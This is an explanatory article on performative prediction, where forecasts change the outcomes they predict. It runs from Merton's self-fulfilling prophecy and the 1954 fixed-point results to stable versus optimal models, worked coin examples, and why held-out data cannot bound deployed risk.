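# Performative prediction: models that change the data they predict

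## Predictions that change what they predict

A prediction is performative when people act on it and thereby change the outcome it was about. Suppose a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a side road. Drivers see the forecast and take the side road, which fills up. Now suppose a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip. The platform puts the clip at the top of the page, and the visitor clicks on it, partly because of its position. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in the survey *Performative Prediction*, use these two cases to distinguish self-negating predictions, which become less true when people act on them, from self-fulfilling ones, which become more true.

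The traffic service at least finds out that something went wrong. The platform records a success, and its logs don't show what the visitor would have watched if a different clip had been at the top.

People sometimes make predictions in order to change the outcome. Some US school districts predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) use this example repeatedly in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. If the help works, the student graduates and the prediction looks wrong, so a model can score badly on accuracy because people used it well.

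Economists and sociologists argued about predictions that change what they predict for most of a century before machine learning researchers took up the subject in 2020. The usual assumption in machine learning that a model does not change the data it predicts helps explain the delay.

### Supervised learning and the fixed distribution

Supervised learning is the standard way to build a predictive model from examples. Each example pairs features, written x, with an outcome, y. For the navigation service, x might hold the hour, the weather and the current speed of cars on a road, and y the number of minutes the drive took. A model is a formula that turns x into a prediction of y. Its parameters, written θ, are the numbers that determine the formula. A simple model has one weight per feature, and a large neural network has billions of weights. Training means searching for the θ whose predictions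 fit a collection of past examples, called the training data.

To say how well a model fits, one needs a loss, which scores a single prediction against its outcome. Squared error is a common choice: a forecast of 20 minutes for a drive that took 26 has a loss of 36. The risk of a model is its average loss over a distribution D, meaning the whole population of cases with their relative frequencies:

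Risk(θ, D) = average of loss(prediction of θ for x, y), over cases (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, because D covers drives that have not happened yet, so engineers estimate it. Before training, they set aside some of the past examples, called held-out data or validation data, and after training they average the model's loss on those examples. They do not reuse the training data because a model can fit the quirks of examples it has already seen. If the errors on three held-out drives are 2, 1 and 4 minutes, the squared losses are 4, 1 and 16, and the estimated risk is their average, 7. A serious test would use the same calculation on thousands of drives.

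The estimate applies to future drives only if they also come from D. This is a reasonable assumption for many tasks. For example, a machine that reads postcodes on envelopes does not alter anyone's handwriting. The usual theory makes this assumption for every task and so, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, leaves out any influence of the model on the data. A popular navigation service violates the assumption when it starts sending drivers down the side road, because this changes the traffic. All of its held-out drives took place before that change.

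### Morgenstern's pessimism and Merton's bank

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, argued in a 1928 book that theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting work, because any forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. He compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can anticipate this, Holmes can anticipate that in turn, and so on without end. The story illustrates the difficulty but doesn't prove Morgenstern's claim, since an endless chain of second guesses does not rule out a forecast that would remain accurate after it was published.

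Twenty years later, the sociologist Robert Merton described and named the opposite case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). His example is an imaginary bank in 1932, solvent and well run, that fails because depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and rush to withdraw their money. He defined the self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. He noted that this does not happen in astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. In a footnote, he mentions the counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. The handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) lists several rediscoveries of these ideas under other names, including Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect".

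Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy is narrower than the one that machine learning later adopted. His prophecy has to be false at first, whereas the later definition includes any prediction that pushes the outcome towards itself. The video platform's prediction can therefore count even though the visitor might well have liked the clip anyway.

Merton worried most about the evidence such prophecies leave behind. After the crash, he wrote, "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof". In his main example, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Exclusion left thousands of Black workers without work after the First World War, and strikebreaking was among the few jobs open to them, so the unionists could point to real strikebreakers. More observation of the same kind would only have confirmed the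 unionists' belief. Merton's evidence against it came from industries where unions had started admitting Black workers and Black strikebreakers had then virtually disappeared.

### When a public forecast can come true

Two formal answers to Morgenstern's pessimism appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, where voters may switch to the predicted winner or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps secret and which does not affect events, from a public one, which people hear and react to. They asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true.

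Let p be the published forecast, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let R(p) be the outcome that follows. A public forecast is correct when R(p) = p, which mathematicians call a fixed point of R. The 1954 result is that such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

The proof uses the gap R(p) − p. At p = 0 the gap cannot be negative because outcomes cannot fall below 0, and at p = 1 it cannot be positive because outcomes cannot exceed 1. Since the gap is continuous, it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge, which must cross the diagonal unless the pencil leaves the paper or the square.

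An election makes a convenient example. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* contains a response function for complacent voters: the closer the forecast is to certainty, the more of the favourite's supporters stay at home, and the closer the race becomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) expresses this as a pull towards one half, with weight 4(p − 0.5)². Take a candidate who would win with probability 0.8 if nobody published anything. Then

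R(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − 0.5)².

Publishing the private forecast, 0.8, lowers the candidate's true chance to 0.692, so the forecast is wrong. Publishing 0.692 instead leaves voters less complacent, which raises the chance to 0.756. If the forecaster could rerun the election and publish the latest chance each time, the next values would be 0.722 and 0.741, and the sequence would converge to about 0.734. This is the fixed point, where the published forecast equals the candidate's true chance.

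If people's response to a forecast jumps at some threshold, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose drivers use a road whenever the published probability of a jam is below 0.5, which makes the actual probability 0.9, and avoid it otherwise, which makes the actual probability 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low and any forecast of 0.5 or more is too high, because the actual probability jumps from above the forecast to below it without ever equaling it.

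Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the serious difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, and that publishing a forecast does not in itself make a correct one impossible. This answers the claim that public forecasts must fail, but it gives an actual forecaster little help. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. This is a problem even in the toy election, where the correct number moves from 0.734 to 0.760 if voters react half as strongly, and no poll taken before publication can measure how strongly they will react.

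Some critics also doubt the continuity assumption, arguing that social reactions are so seldom continuous that the theorem rarely applies, as Polakow, Gebbie and Flint (2023) report in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance*. Small jumps matter little. A vote share always moves in steps because voters come in whole numbers, but in a large electorate a forecast can still be very close to the truth. The serious problems arise when many people share a threshold, as on the road above. Separately, Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, added uncertainty to a model of market exchange and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

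Recent work avoids the problem caused by the jump by letting the forecaster randomise. On the troublesome road, if a service tosses a coin to choose between publishing 0.49 and 0.50, its average forecast is 0.495, and jams occur on half of the days. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) turns this kind of idea into a general and efficient method that does not require the response to be continuous. The forecasts are calibrated, which roughly means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, but this is guaranteed only relative to a chosen set of checks. In the paper's worked cases, the checks vary smoothly with the forecast, so they barely distinguish 0.49 from 0.50. Someone who grouped the days by the exact number published would find jams on 90% of the days in one group and 10% in the other. The method also requires the forecaster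 to publish forecasts and record what follows, so old data are not enough.

A forecast that comes true may still be a poor one. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* also describes a self-fulfilling response, in which the chance of an event moves part of the way toward the forecast p. The resulting chance is R(p) = αp + (1 − α)q, where q is the chance without any forecast and α is the strength of the pull. The visible error is p − R(p) = (1 − α)(p − q). With α = 0.75, a forecast of 0.6 raises the chance of an event from 0.2 to 0.5. The forecast then appears to be off by 0.1, although it was 0.4 above the chance the event would have had without it.

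At α = 1 every forecast comes true, so calibration gives no basis for choosing which one to publish. Average squared error does differ between forecasts. It equals p(1 − p), so a forecast of 0.5 turns the event into a coin flip and gets the worst possible score, 0.25, while forecasts of 0 and 1 both get a perfect 0. Perdomo proves more generally that a predictor can pass every calibration check on the data it brings about and still have the highest loss of all the available predictors, when each is judged on its own data. Accuracy also gives no basis for choosing between the two perfect forecasts, even though for Merton's bank one means a sound bank and the other a ruined one.

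### Drift and Goodhart's law

Engineers expect predictive models to get worse over time as tastes, prices and seasons change. They usually call this drift and respond by retraining the model on newer data. A performative change, which the model's own predictions cause, looks the same in monitoring because in both cases the new data stop resembling the old.

In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) call a shift in the data exogenous if it comes from outside, through seasons, policy or markets, and endogenous if the deployed model causes it. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the data would have changed in the same way under a different model, and a log from one model in one period isn't enough to determine that. Real systems usually contain both kinds of shift at once, so Lee and Zrnic describe the data in each period as a weighted mixture of a part that responds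 to the model and a part that changes independently of it.

Retraining on fresh data corrects for drift, provided the world does not change too fast between collection and use. It helps less with a performative shift, because the data show how people respond to the current model, and they may respond differently to its replacement.

Goodhart's law is more closely related to performative prediction. The economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and found that the measures' old relationship with inflation broke down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) cites Marilyn Strathern's popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Some performative effects fit the law exactly. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books because an admissions model treats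 the number of books at home as a sign of a promising student. The purchase doesn't change the child's prospects as a student, so the feature loses its predictive value.

But as the same survey notes, the drivers on the congested side road were not gaming anything. They believed the forecast and wanted to get home. Performativity requires only that people act on a prediction, with no need for a target or manipulation. It also covers cases in which the statistical relationship grows stronger, as when depositors who believe a rumour make it accurate, whereas Goodhart's law concerns relationships that collapse.

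### The step into machine learning

Economists built on the 1954 proofs to develop rational expectations, a theory in which people's forecasts already take account of how the economy works. Sociologists studied cases where a theory changed what it described. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, cite the best-known example, Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo's study of how a formula for pricing options shaped traders' behaviour until market prices came to resemble those it predicted. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes sentences that carry out an act by being spoken, such as "I apologize".

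Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced a machine learning version of this idea in 2020 in *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021). In their opening example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They kept the loss and the average from ordinary supervised learning and changed only the data distribution. They replaced the fixed distribution D with D(θ), the distribution that appears once the bank deploys model θ, so the choice of model also determines the data on which it is evaluated.

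The new setting is harder than Simon's in several ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that the economists had a single public number and a single outcome, while a bank's model issues a separate prediction for each applicant, and applicants may change their features as well as their outcomes. The economists also assumed that a perfect private forecast was available. A model with limited parameters may be unable to forecast perfectly even when its predictions have no effect. As a result, a model can fit the data it brings about better than any other model would, yet have a higher loss than another model has on the data that other model brings about.

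## The distribution map, stable models and optimal models

A bank choosing between two models for predicting loan defaults needs to know how well each one will predict after applicants have reacted to it. This depends on D(θ), the distribution of the data that results from using model θ. The distribution map is the rule that assigns D(θ) to each model θ. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, the map does not specify a mechanism. The bank might charge some applicants more interest, applicants might pay off a credit card to look safer, or both might happen, and D(θ) describes only the resulting data.

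### What the map assumes

The distribution map depends only on the model currently deployed. If the bank deploys model A, then model B, then A again, D(θ) gives the same data distribution for both periods under A. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment that always reacts to a model as if it were the first one deployed. In practice, applicants who opened new credit lines to improve their scores under model B may still have them when the bank returns to A, so the data from the two periods may differ.

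In the map, the model is also the only cause of change. D(θ) can't represent a recession that raises defaults under every model, so Lee and Zrnic had to add a separate component for outside shifts.

The definition doesn't specify how long people take to react to a model. Traffic may settle within hours of a change in a navigation service, while loan applicants may need years to learn what a new model rewards. D(θ) describes the data only after people have finished reacting. To study the data before then, Brown and colleagues (summarised by Kehrenberg and colleagues) replaced D(θ) with a transition map, which computes the next period's distribution from the deployed model and the current distribution.

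D(θ) depends on the model's exact parameters, although few applicants will know them. In some variants of the theory, people react only to the model's predictions, so two models that always make the same predictions lead to the same data.

### Stable and optimal

To compare models, one needs the risk of one model on another model's data:

Risk(φ, D(θ)) = average loss of model φ on the data that model θ brings about.

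A bank estimates this number whenever it tests a candidate φ on loans it made under its current model θ. The deployed risk of a model, which Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call its performative risk, is its risk on its own data:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ is stable if no other model beats it on the data it brings about:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(θ)) for every model φ.

It is optimal if no other model has a lower deployed risk:

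Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(φ, D(φ)) for every model φ.

The two definitions differ only in the last θ or φ. Stability is checked by testing every rival on data from the model already in use, while optimality is checked by testing each rival on the data that would appear if the bank deployed it. Retraining a stable model on its own data returns the same model, so the bank has no reason to change it. An optimal model never has a higher deployed risk than a stable one, because the stable model is one of its rivals. If predictions have no effect, D(θ) is the same for all models and both definitions reduce to the ordinary best fit.

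### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each toss has one feature, X, which is +1 or −1, and an outcome, Y, which is 1 or 0. A model has a single parameter θ between 0 and 1, and its forecast of the chance that Y = 1 is 1/2 + θX. The actual chance is

1/2 + μX + εθX.

Here μ is the strength of the natural link between X and Y, and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence on Y. Let both be 0.2. If the model always forecasts 1/2, so that θ = 0, a toss with X = +1 comes up 1 with probability 0.7. Increasing θ moves the forecasts further from 1/2, which raises that probability and lowers the one for X = −1, so the forecasts are partly self-fulfilling.

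Write m for μ + εθ, so that the actual chance under model θ is 1/2 + mX. With squared loss, the risk of a model φ on these data is

Risk(φ, D(θ)) = 1/4 − m² + (φ − m)².

The term 1/4 − m² comes from the coin's randomness and remains even if the forecaster knows the exact chances. The term (φ − m)² is the penalty for forecasting a chance other than the true one.

An engineer who ignores the forecast's influence sets ε to zero. Then m = μ, and the best model is θ = μ = 0.2. Data collected before any model existed would lead to the same answer.

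The best fit to the data from any θ is φ = m = μ + εθ. A stable model must be its own best fit, so θ = μ + εθ, which gives θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

For the optimal model, φ and θ have to be the same from the start, because changing the model also changes the data. Putting θ in place of φ gives

PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ².

This curve is lowest where its slope, −0.4 + 1.2θ, is zero, so the optimal model is θ = 1/3. In general, the optimal model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), provided that ε is below 1/2 and this value lies in the allowed range.

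The table gives the risk of each of the three models on the data that each of them brings about.

| Model tested | Data from θ = 0.2 | Data from θ = 0.25 | Data from θ = 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary) | 0.1940 | 0.1900 | 0.1833 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.1925 | 0.1875 | 0.1792 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.2011 | 0.1944 | 0.1833 |

The deployed risks, on the diagonal, are 0.194, 0.1875 and 0.1833. In the middle column the stable model has the lowest risk, as the definition of stability requires. In the last column the optimal model has a higher risk than the stable model, even though the data come from deploying the optimal model.

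This happens because the optimal model's forecasts are more extreme than the actual chances. When X = +1, it forecasts 0.833, but the actual chance once it is deployed is 0.767. The stable model's forecast of 0.75 matches the actual chance. The more extreme forecasts are slightly less accurate, but they also push the coin further from fifty-fifty, which makes it easier to predict, and in this example the second effect is larger. Lowering deployed risk by moving the data is called steering.

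### Committing to a model

A team that deployed the optimal model and then retrained would abandon it. The best fit to the resulting data is θ = 0.267, with an apparent risk of 0.1789. But deploying this new model would make the coin less biased and raise the risk to 0.1860, which is worse than the optimal model's 0.1833.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable models with Nash equilibria and optimal models with Stackelberg equilibria, two concepts from game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's choice is the best reply to the other players' choices. The players here are the bank, which chooses a model, and the population, whose reaction produces the data. A stable model is the bank's best reply to the current data, and those data are already the population's reaction to that model.

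In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and commits, knowing how the other will respond. A bank that can predict the response to its models takes it into account when choosing one, and then does not retrain. Such a bank does at least as well as it would with the stable model, since it could always commit to that model. But it has to know D(θ) for models it has never deployed.

### Why a stable model can still be poor

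Checking whether a model is stable takes only one deployment. The bank collects data under its current model, fits the best model to those data and sees whether it does any better on them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. The check uses no data from the deployment of any other model, so it cannot reveal that another model would do better once deployed. Showing that a model is optimal would require such data for every alternative, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no data set that records a real distribution map.

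With the coin, settling for the stable model costs only 0.004. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that the cost can be as large as one likes. In their construction, the data consist of a single number z, and deploying model θ moves z to εθ. The loss is

−βθz + (γ/2)θ².

This rewards a model for having the same sign as z and penalises large parameters. Take β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.8, and let θ range from −1 to 1. If the deployed model is θ = 0, then z = 0 and only the penalty θ²/2 remains. The best fit is again 0, so this model is stable, and it is the only one that is. Deploying a model θ gives z = 0.8θ, so its deployed risk is −0.8θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.3θ². The stable model's deployed risk of 0 is therefore the highest in the range, while the models at 1 and −1 have the lowest, −0.3. Widening the range to between −10 and 10 lowers the best deployed risk to −30 but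 leaves the stable model at 0.

A team that started at θ = 1 and kept retraining would move to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on towards 0. Each new model would fit the latest data better than the model it replaced but have a higher deployed risk.

The loss in that construction is artificial, but the same problem occurs with ordinary probability forecasts in Perdomo's example of the calibrated predictor with the highest loss. In that example, the chance of an event is 0.01 above the forecast if the forecast is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Choosing at random between 0.5 and a very slightly higher number is very nearly stable, with a deployed risk of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0, or always forecasting 1, would reduce the risk to 0.01.

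There may be no stable model if outcomes change abruptly as the model changes, as with the drivers who shared a threshold. Suppose the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 when it is higher. Retraining then makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that 1/2 is still an optimal forecast. Its deployed risk is 0.25, but someone who looked only at the data it produces would call it a bad forecast, because the outcome is always 1.

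### Sensitivity and the distance between the two models

These failures raise the question of when a stable model is good enough. The standard answer depends on how much the data distribution changes when the model changes, and measuring that requires a distance between distributions.

The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the earth mover's distance, W. Each distribution is like a pile of earth, high where cases are common and low where they are rare. The work of moving earth is the amount moved times the distance it travels, and W is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other. If every applicant's recorded debt falls by 3 units, the distance between the old and new distributions is 3. If only a tenth of the applicants make that change, it is 0.3.

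A distribution map has sensitivity ε if, for all models θ and φ,

W(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε × (distance between θ and φ).

The distance between models is the straight-line distance between their parameters. In the coin example, moving θ from 0.2 to 0.25 changes the outcome of one toss in a hundred, which is an earth mover's distance of 0.01. This is 0.2 times the 0.05 change in θ, so the coin's sensitivity is exactly the ε in its formula, 0.2.

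If the distribution map has finite sensitivity, the data distribution cannot jump when the model's parameters change slightly. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that at least one stable model exists if sensitivity is finite, the parameters lie in a closed, bounded and convex range, and the loss is continuous and convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) in the parameters. Decisions based on cutoffs can violate the finite-sensitivity condition. Farina and Perdomo mention schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. If a tiny change in the model moves a large group of students with identical records across the threshold, they all gain or lose help at once.

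The distance theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues states that every stable model and every optimal model lie within

2Lε/γ

of each other. It has three conditions. The map must have sensitivity ε. The loss may change by at most L when a data point moves by one unit. And the loss must be strongly convex with constant γ, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere in θ at least as much as the parabola (γ/2)θ². As a result, using a model at distance d from the best fit costs at least (γ/2)d² in extra risk.

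The proof is short. Call the stable model S, the optimal model O and the distance between them d. Then

PR(S) + (γ/2)d² ≤ Risk(O, D(S)) ≤ PR(O) + Lεd ≤ PR(S) + Lεd.

The first inequality holds because S is the best fit to its own data, so O does worse on that data by at least (γ/2)d². The second holds because the data from S and the data from O differ by at most εd, so switching from one to the other changes the loss by at most Lεd. The third holds because O has the lowest deployed risk. Cancelling PR(S) leaves (γ/2)d² ≤ Lεd, and so d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

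For the coin, L and γ are both 2, so the theorem gives a maximum distance of 0.4. The true distance is 0.083, so the bound is loose, but it still excludes part of the range from 0 to 1. The theorem bounds a distance between parameters, but a bank cares about risk. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also derive a bound on the gap in deployed risk. For the coin this bound is 1.36, which is useless because no model in the example has a deployed risk above 0.45.

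Even the bound on distance is uninformative once it exceeds the size of the parameter range. In the construction by Miller and colleagues, it allows a distance of 1.6 from the stable model at 0, although no model is more than 1 away. Widening the range doesn't help, because L grows with it. Miller and colleagues argue that L is large enough to cause this problem in many settings. With squared loss, for example, the further off a forecast already is, the more its loss changes when the outcome moves by one unit.

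Strong convexity is also a demanding condition. Farina and Perdomo note that squared loss and log loss, the two most common losses in machine learning, are generally not strongly convex at individual data points unless one adds a penalty on large parameters. A penalty raises γ and tightens the bound, but the stable models are then those of the altered loss. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that adding a penalty can eliminate the equilibria that mattered in the original problem.

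A similar result holds for populations with memory, where the optimal model is the one with the lowest risk after the bank has kept it in place until the data stop changing. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) cites a theorem by Brown and colleagues that stable models are close to this optimum, again under conditions on the loss and on how smoothly the data respond.

### Low risk and people's welfare

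"Optimal" here means only that the average loss is as low as possible. Suppose that in the coin example Y = 1 means a borrower repays a loan, and X splits borrowers into two equal groups. With no influence from the model, 70% of one group and 30% of the other repay. Under the stable model the figures are 75% and 25%, and under the optimal model they are about 77% and 23%. In each case, half of all borrowers repay. The optimal model has the lowest risk because it makes borrowers more predictable, partly by making the group less likely to repay default more often.

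The loss can measure something other than accuracy. Perdomo mentions −Y, which rewards a model for raising the outcome itself. For these borrowers, every model would have the same loss under −Y, because the gain in one group's outcomes cancels the drop in the other's. A bank that wanted to avoid widening the gap would have to include the gap in its objective.

*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) examines this conflict in a model of people who play games on a network and react to predictions about one another. In this model, greater accuracy can come with lower social welfare. When predictions are influential enough, several different predictions can be equally accurate but leave people better or worse off, and whoever issues the predictions chooses among them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) warns that a profit-maximising firm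 could use such influence for goals that conflict with social welfare.

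## What held-out data can and cannot measure

A bank that wants a new model for predicting defaults has to test the candidates on held-out loans from its own past. The borrowers in these records reacted to interest rates set the old way, so the records don't show how borrowers would react to rates set using one of the candidates.

The argument against relying on this test has four premises:

1. Held-out loss estimates Risk(θ, D(φ)), where θ is the candidate and φ is the rule in force when the bank gathered the data.
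2. After deployment, the bank's average loss is Risk(θ, D(θ)), the deployed risk.
3. These two numbers differ whenever the move from D(φ) to D(θ) changes the candidate's average loss.
4. Examples from D(φ) alone place no limit on D(θ).

If all four are true, held-out loss alone does not bound the deployed risk. The rule φ does not have to be a machine learning model. For example, if loan officers used to set interest rates by judgement, those rates affected who defaulted, and the records describe borrowers under those rates.

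Hardt and Mendler-Dünner write the difference between the two risks as a separate term:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation is true by definition, but it separates two ways of reaching a low deployed risk. A video platform can lower the first term by finding out what its visitors already like, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It can also lower the term in brackets by steering, which means pushing visitors towards clips that make their behaviour easier to predict. Held-out data measure only the first term. The term in brackets can also be positive, as when drivers fill the side road that a navigation service forecast to be empty.

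Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues point out that D(θ) is what researchers in causal inference call an interventional distribution, meaning the distribution of data that would result from setting the model to θ. The bank is therefore asking a causal question, but its records come from a period when it had not made the change in question.

### Three worlds with the same past

We can prove with the biased coin from the previous section that old data place no limit on D(θ). The coin comes up 1 with probability 1/2 + μX + εθX. Let the natural link μ be 0.2 again, and let the old model be θ = 0, which always forecasts 1/2. The forecast's influence, εθX, is then zero for every ε, so tosses come up 1 with probability 0.7 when X = +1 and 0.3 when X = −1.

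An engineer studies these tosses and proposes θ = 0.2. Its forecasts, 0.7 and 0.3, match the past frequencies exactly, and its held-out loss is 0.21. The table shows what happens after deployment in three worlds that differ only in ε.

| World | Held-out loss | Chance of a 1 after deployment, if X = +1 | Deployed risk | Steering term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling, ε = 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.194 | −0.016 |
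| No influence, ε = 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Self-negating, ε = −0.2 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.226 | +0.016 |

Any record of past tosses is equally probable in all of these worlds, so no analysis of the record can favour one of them. The forecast of 0.7 misses the new chance by 0.04 in both the first world and the last, but the deployed risks differ because the coin has become easier to predict in one and harder in the other.

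Held-out testing can also lead the engineer to choose the wrong model. A model with θ = 0.3 has a held-out loss of 0.22, so the engineer would reject it in favour of θ = 0.2. In the self-fulfilling world, its deployed risk would be 0.184, compared with 0.194 for θ = 0.2.

The proof also works when the old model influenced the data. Suppose the old model was θ = 0.1 and tosses with X = +1 again came up 1 with probability 0.7. The data then show that μ + 0.1ε = 0.2, but they don't determine μ and ε separately. The natural link μ could be 0.18 with ε = 0.2, or 0.22 with ε = −0.2. Deploying θ = 0.2 would give a risk of 0.202 in the first case and 0.218 in the second.

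In these worlds, the forecast can influence the coin only mildly. If it could affect the coin in any way, every toss after deployment might agree with it, for a risk of 0.09, or every toss might go against it, for a risk of 0.49. This model's loss would fall within that range on any data, so the past tosses don't rule out any possible value of the risk. This result concerns what the data can settle and does not imply that real gaps are large. In the table, the gap is less than 8% of the held-out loss.

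*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* derives the size of the gap when the outcome is a function of the features, plus α times the prediction, plus random noise. If the best possible model for data gathered under one set of predictions is tested after another set has replaced them, its average squared loss rises by α² times the average squared difference between the two sets. For example, if every extra dollar in a website's estimate of a house's value adds 50 cents to the sale price, and the new estimates differ from the old ones by $10,000, the model's predictions of sale prices will be off by a further $5,000. The gap can be negative in the coin example but not here, because the amount of noise is fixed and influence therefore cannot make prices easier to predict.

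### Larger and later test sets

More held-out data does not close the gap, because it only makes the estimate of the risk on the old data more precise. With 10,000 held-out tosses, the estimated loss will usually fall within 0.004 of 0.21, and with a million, within 0.0004. Neither range includes 0.194 or 0.226. An engineer who mistakes this estimate for the deployed risk will become more confident in an incorrect value as the test set grows.

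*Performative Learning Theory* adds this problem to the standard theory of how well a model fitted to a sample will do on the whole population. That theory deals with uncertainty about what the population is like, which a larger sample reduces. When predictions influence outcomes, how the population will react is also uncertain.

Newer data help with drift, but even last month's borrowers were responding to interest rates set by the old rule. Testing on another bank's loans has a similar limitation, since those borrowers reacted to that bank's rule. The other bank's records contain reactions to the candidate model only if that bank has already deployed it.

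### Filling the gap with assumptions

A bank that knew the sensitivity ε could limit the gap, by the same step as in the proof of the distance theorem. The deployed risk of θ differs from its risk on the old data by at most

Lε × (distance between θ and φ),

where L again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the model θ = 0.2, turning a 1 into a 0 changes the loss by at most 0.4, so L is 0.4. With a sensitivity of 0.2 and a distance of 0.2 from the old model, the limit is 0.016. This is exactly the gap in the self-fulfilling and self-negating worlds. (Sensitivity ignores the sign of the influence, so it is 0.2 in both.)

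Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) use such bounds in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* to rule out models without deploying them. Suppose the engineer somehow knew that the coin's sensitivity was at most 0.1. The deployed risk of θ = 0.2 would then lie between 0.202 and 0.218. The model θ = 0.5 has a held-out loss of 0.30, so its deployed risk would be at least 0.25. The engineer could safely reject it because 0.25 is higher than 0.218.

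An engineer cannot estimate ε from one deployment, because data from the old model are the same whether the sensitivity is 0 or 0.2. With a second deployment, the engineer can measure how far the data moved for one change of parameters. This gives a minimum for ε, since another change of the same size might move the data further. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that for a traffic app ε is roughly proportional to the number of users. That could support a reasonable guess, but it relies on a fact about the app's market that the engineer could not learn from a test set of past drives.

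A lender that knew exactly how interest rates affect repayment could go beyond a general bound by calculating D(θ) for any candidate model and evaluating the candidate offline. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review several models of how predictions affect people, including ones where predictions change only outcomes and ones where people spend effort or money to change their features. They report that when data are scarce, even an approximate model of these effects can do better than a search without assumptions. But if the assumed mechanism is wrong, collecting more data will not remove the resulting error. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* proves that old records generally cannot reveal the mechanism if the old predictions were a fixed function of people's features, even if the lender logged every prediction.

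*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) examines how much assumptions can help in medicine. Suppose a hospital has run a randomised trial of a model that suggests diagnoses from chest X-rays, and engineers have since built a more accurate model. The suggestions do not change which disease a patient has, so old X-rays with confirmed diagnoses are a fair test of the new model's accuracy. But they don't measure its effect on survival, which depends on what radiologists do with the suggestions.

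Zhang and colleagues assume that a correct suggestion never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. They also assume that radiologists rely more on a model that performs better for a given type of patient, which helps patients when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong. These assumptions, combined with data from the earlier trial, give lower and upper limits on average survival under the new model. The first assumption fails if doctors tend to act against the model's suggestions. Trial data can contradict the assumptions but cannot confirm that they hold for a model that was not in the trial.

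### Where held-out tests are sound

In some subjects, outside knowledge is enough to set ε to zero. No forecast affects the orbit of Halley's comet, so D(θ) is the same for every model and the steering term disappears. Held-out loss then estimates the deployed risk, apart from sampling error and drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of performative prediction, gives weather prediction as a field where feedback is less common.

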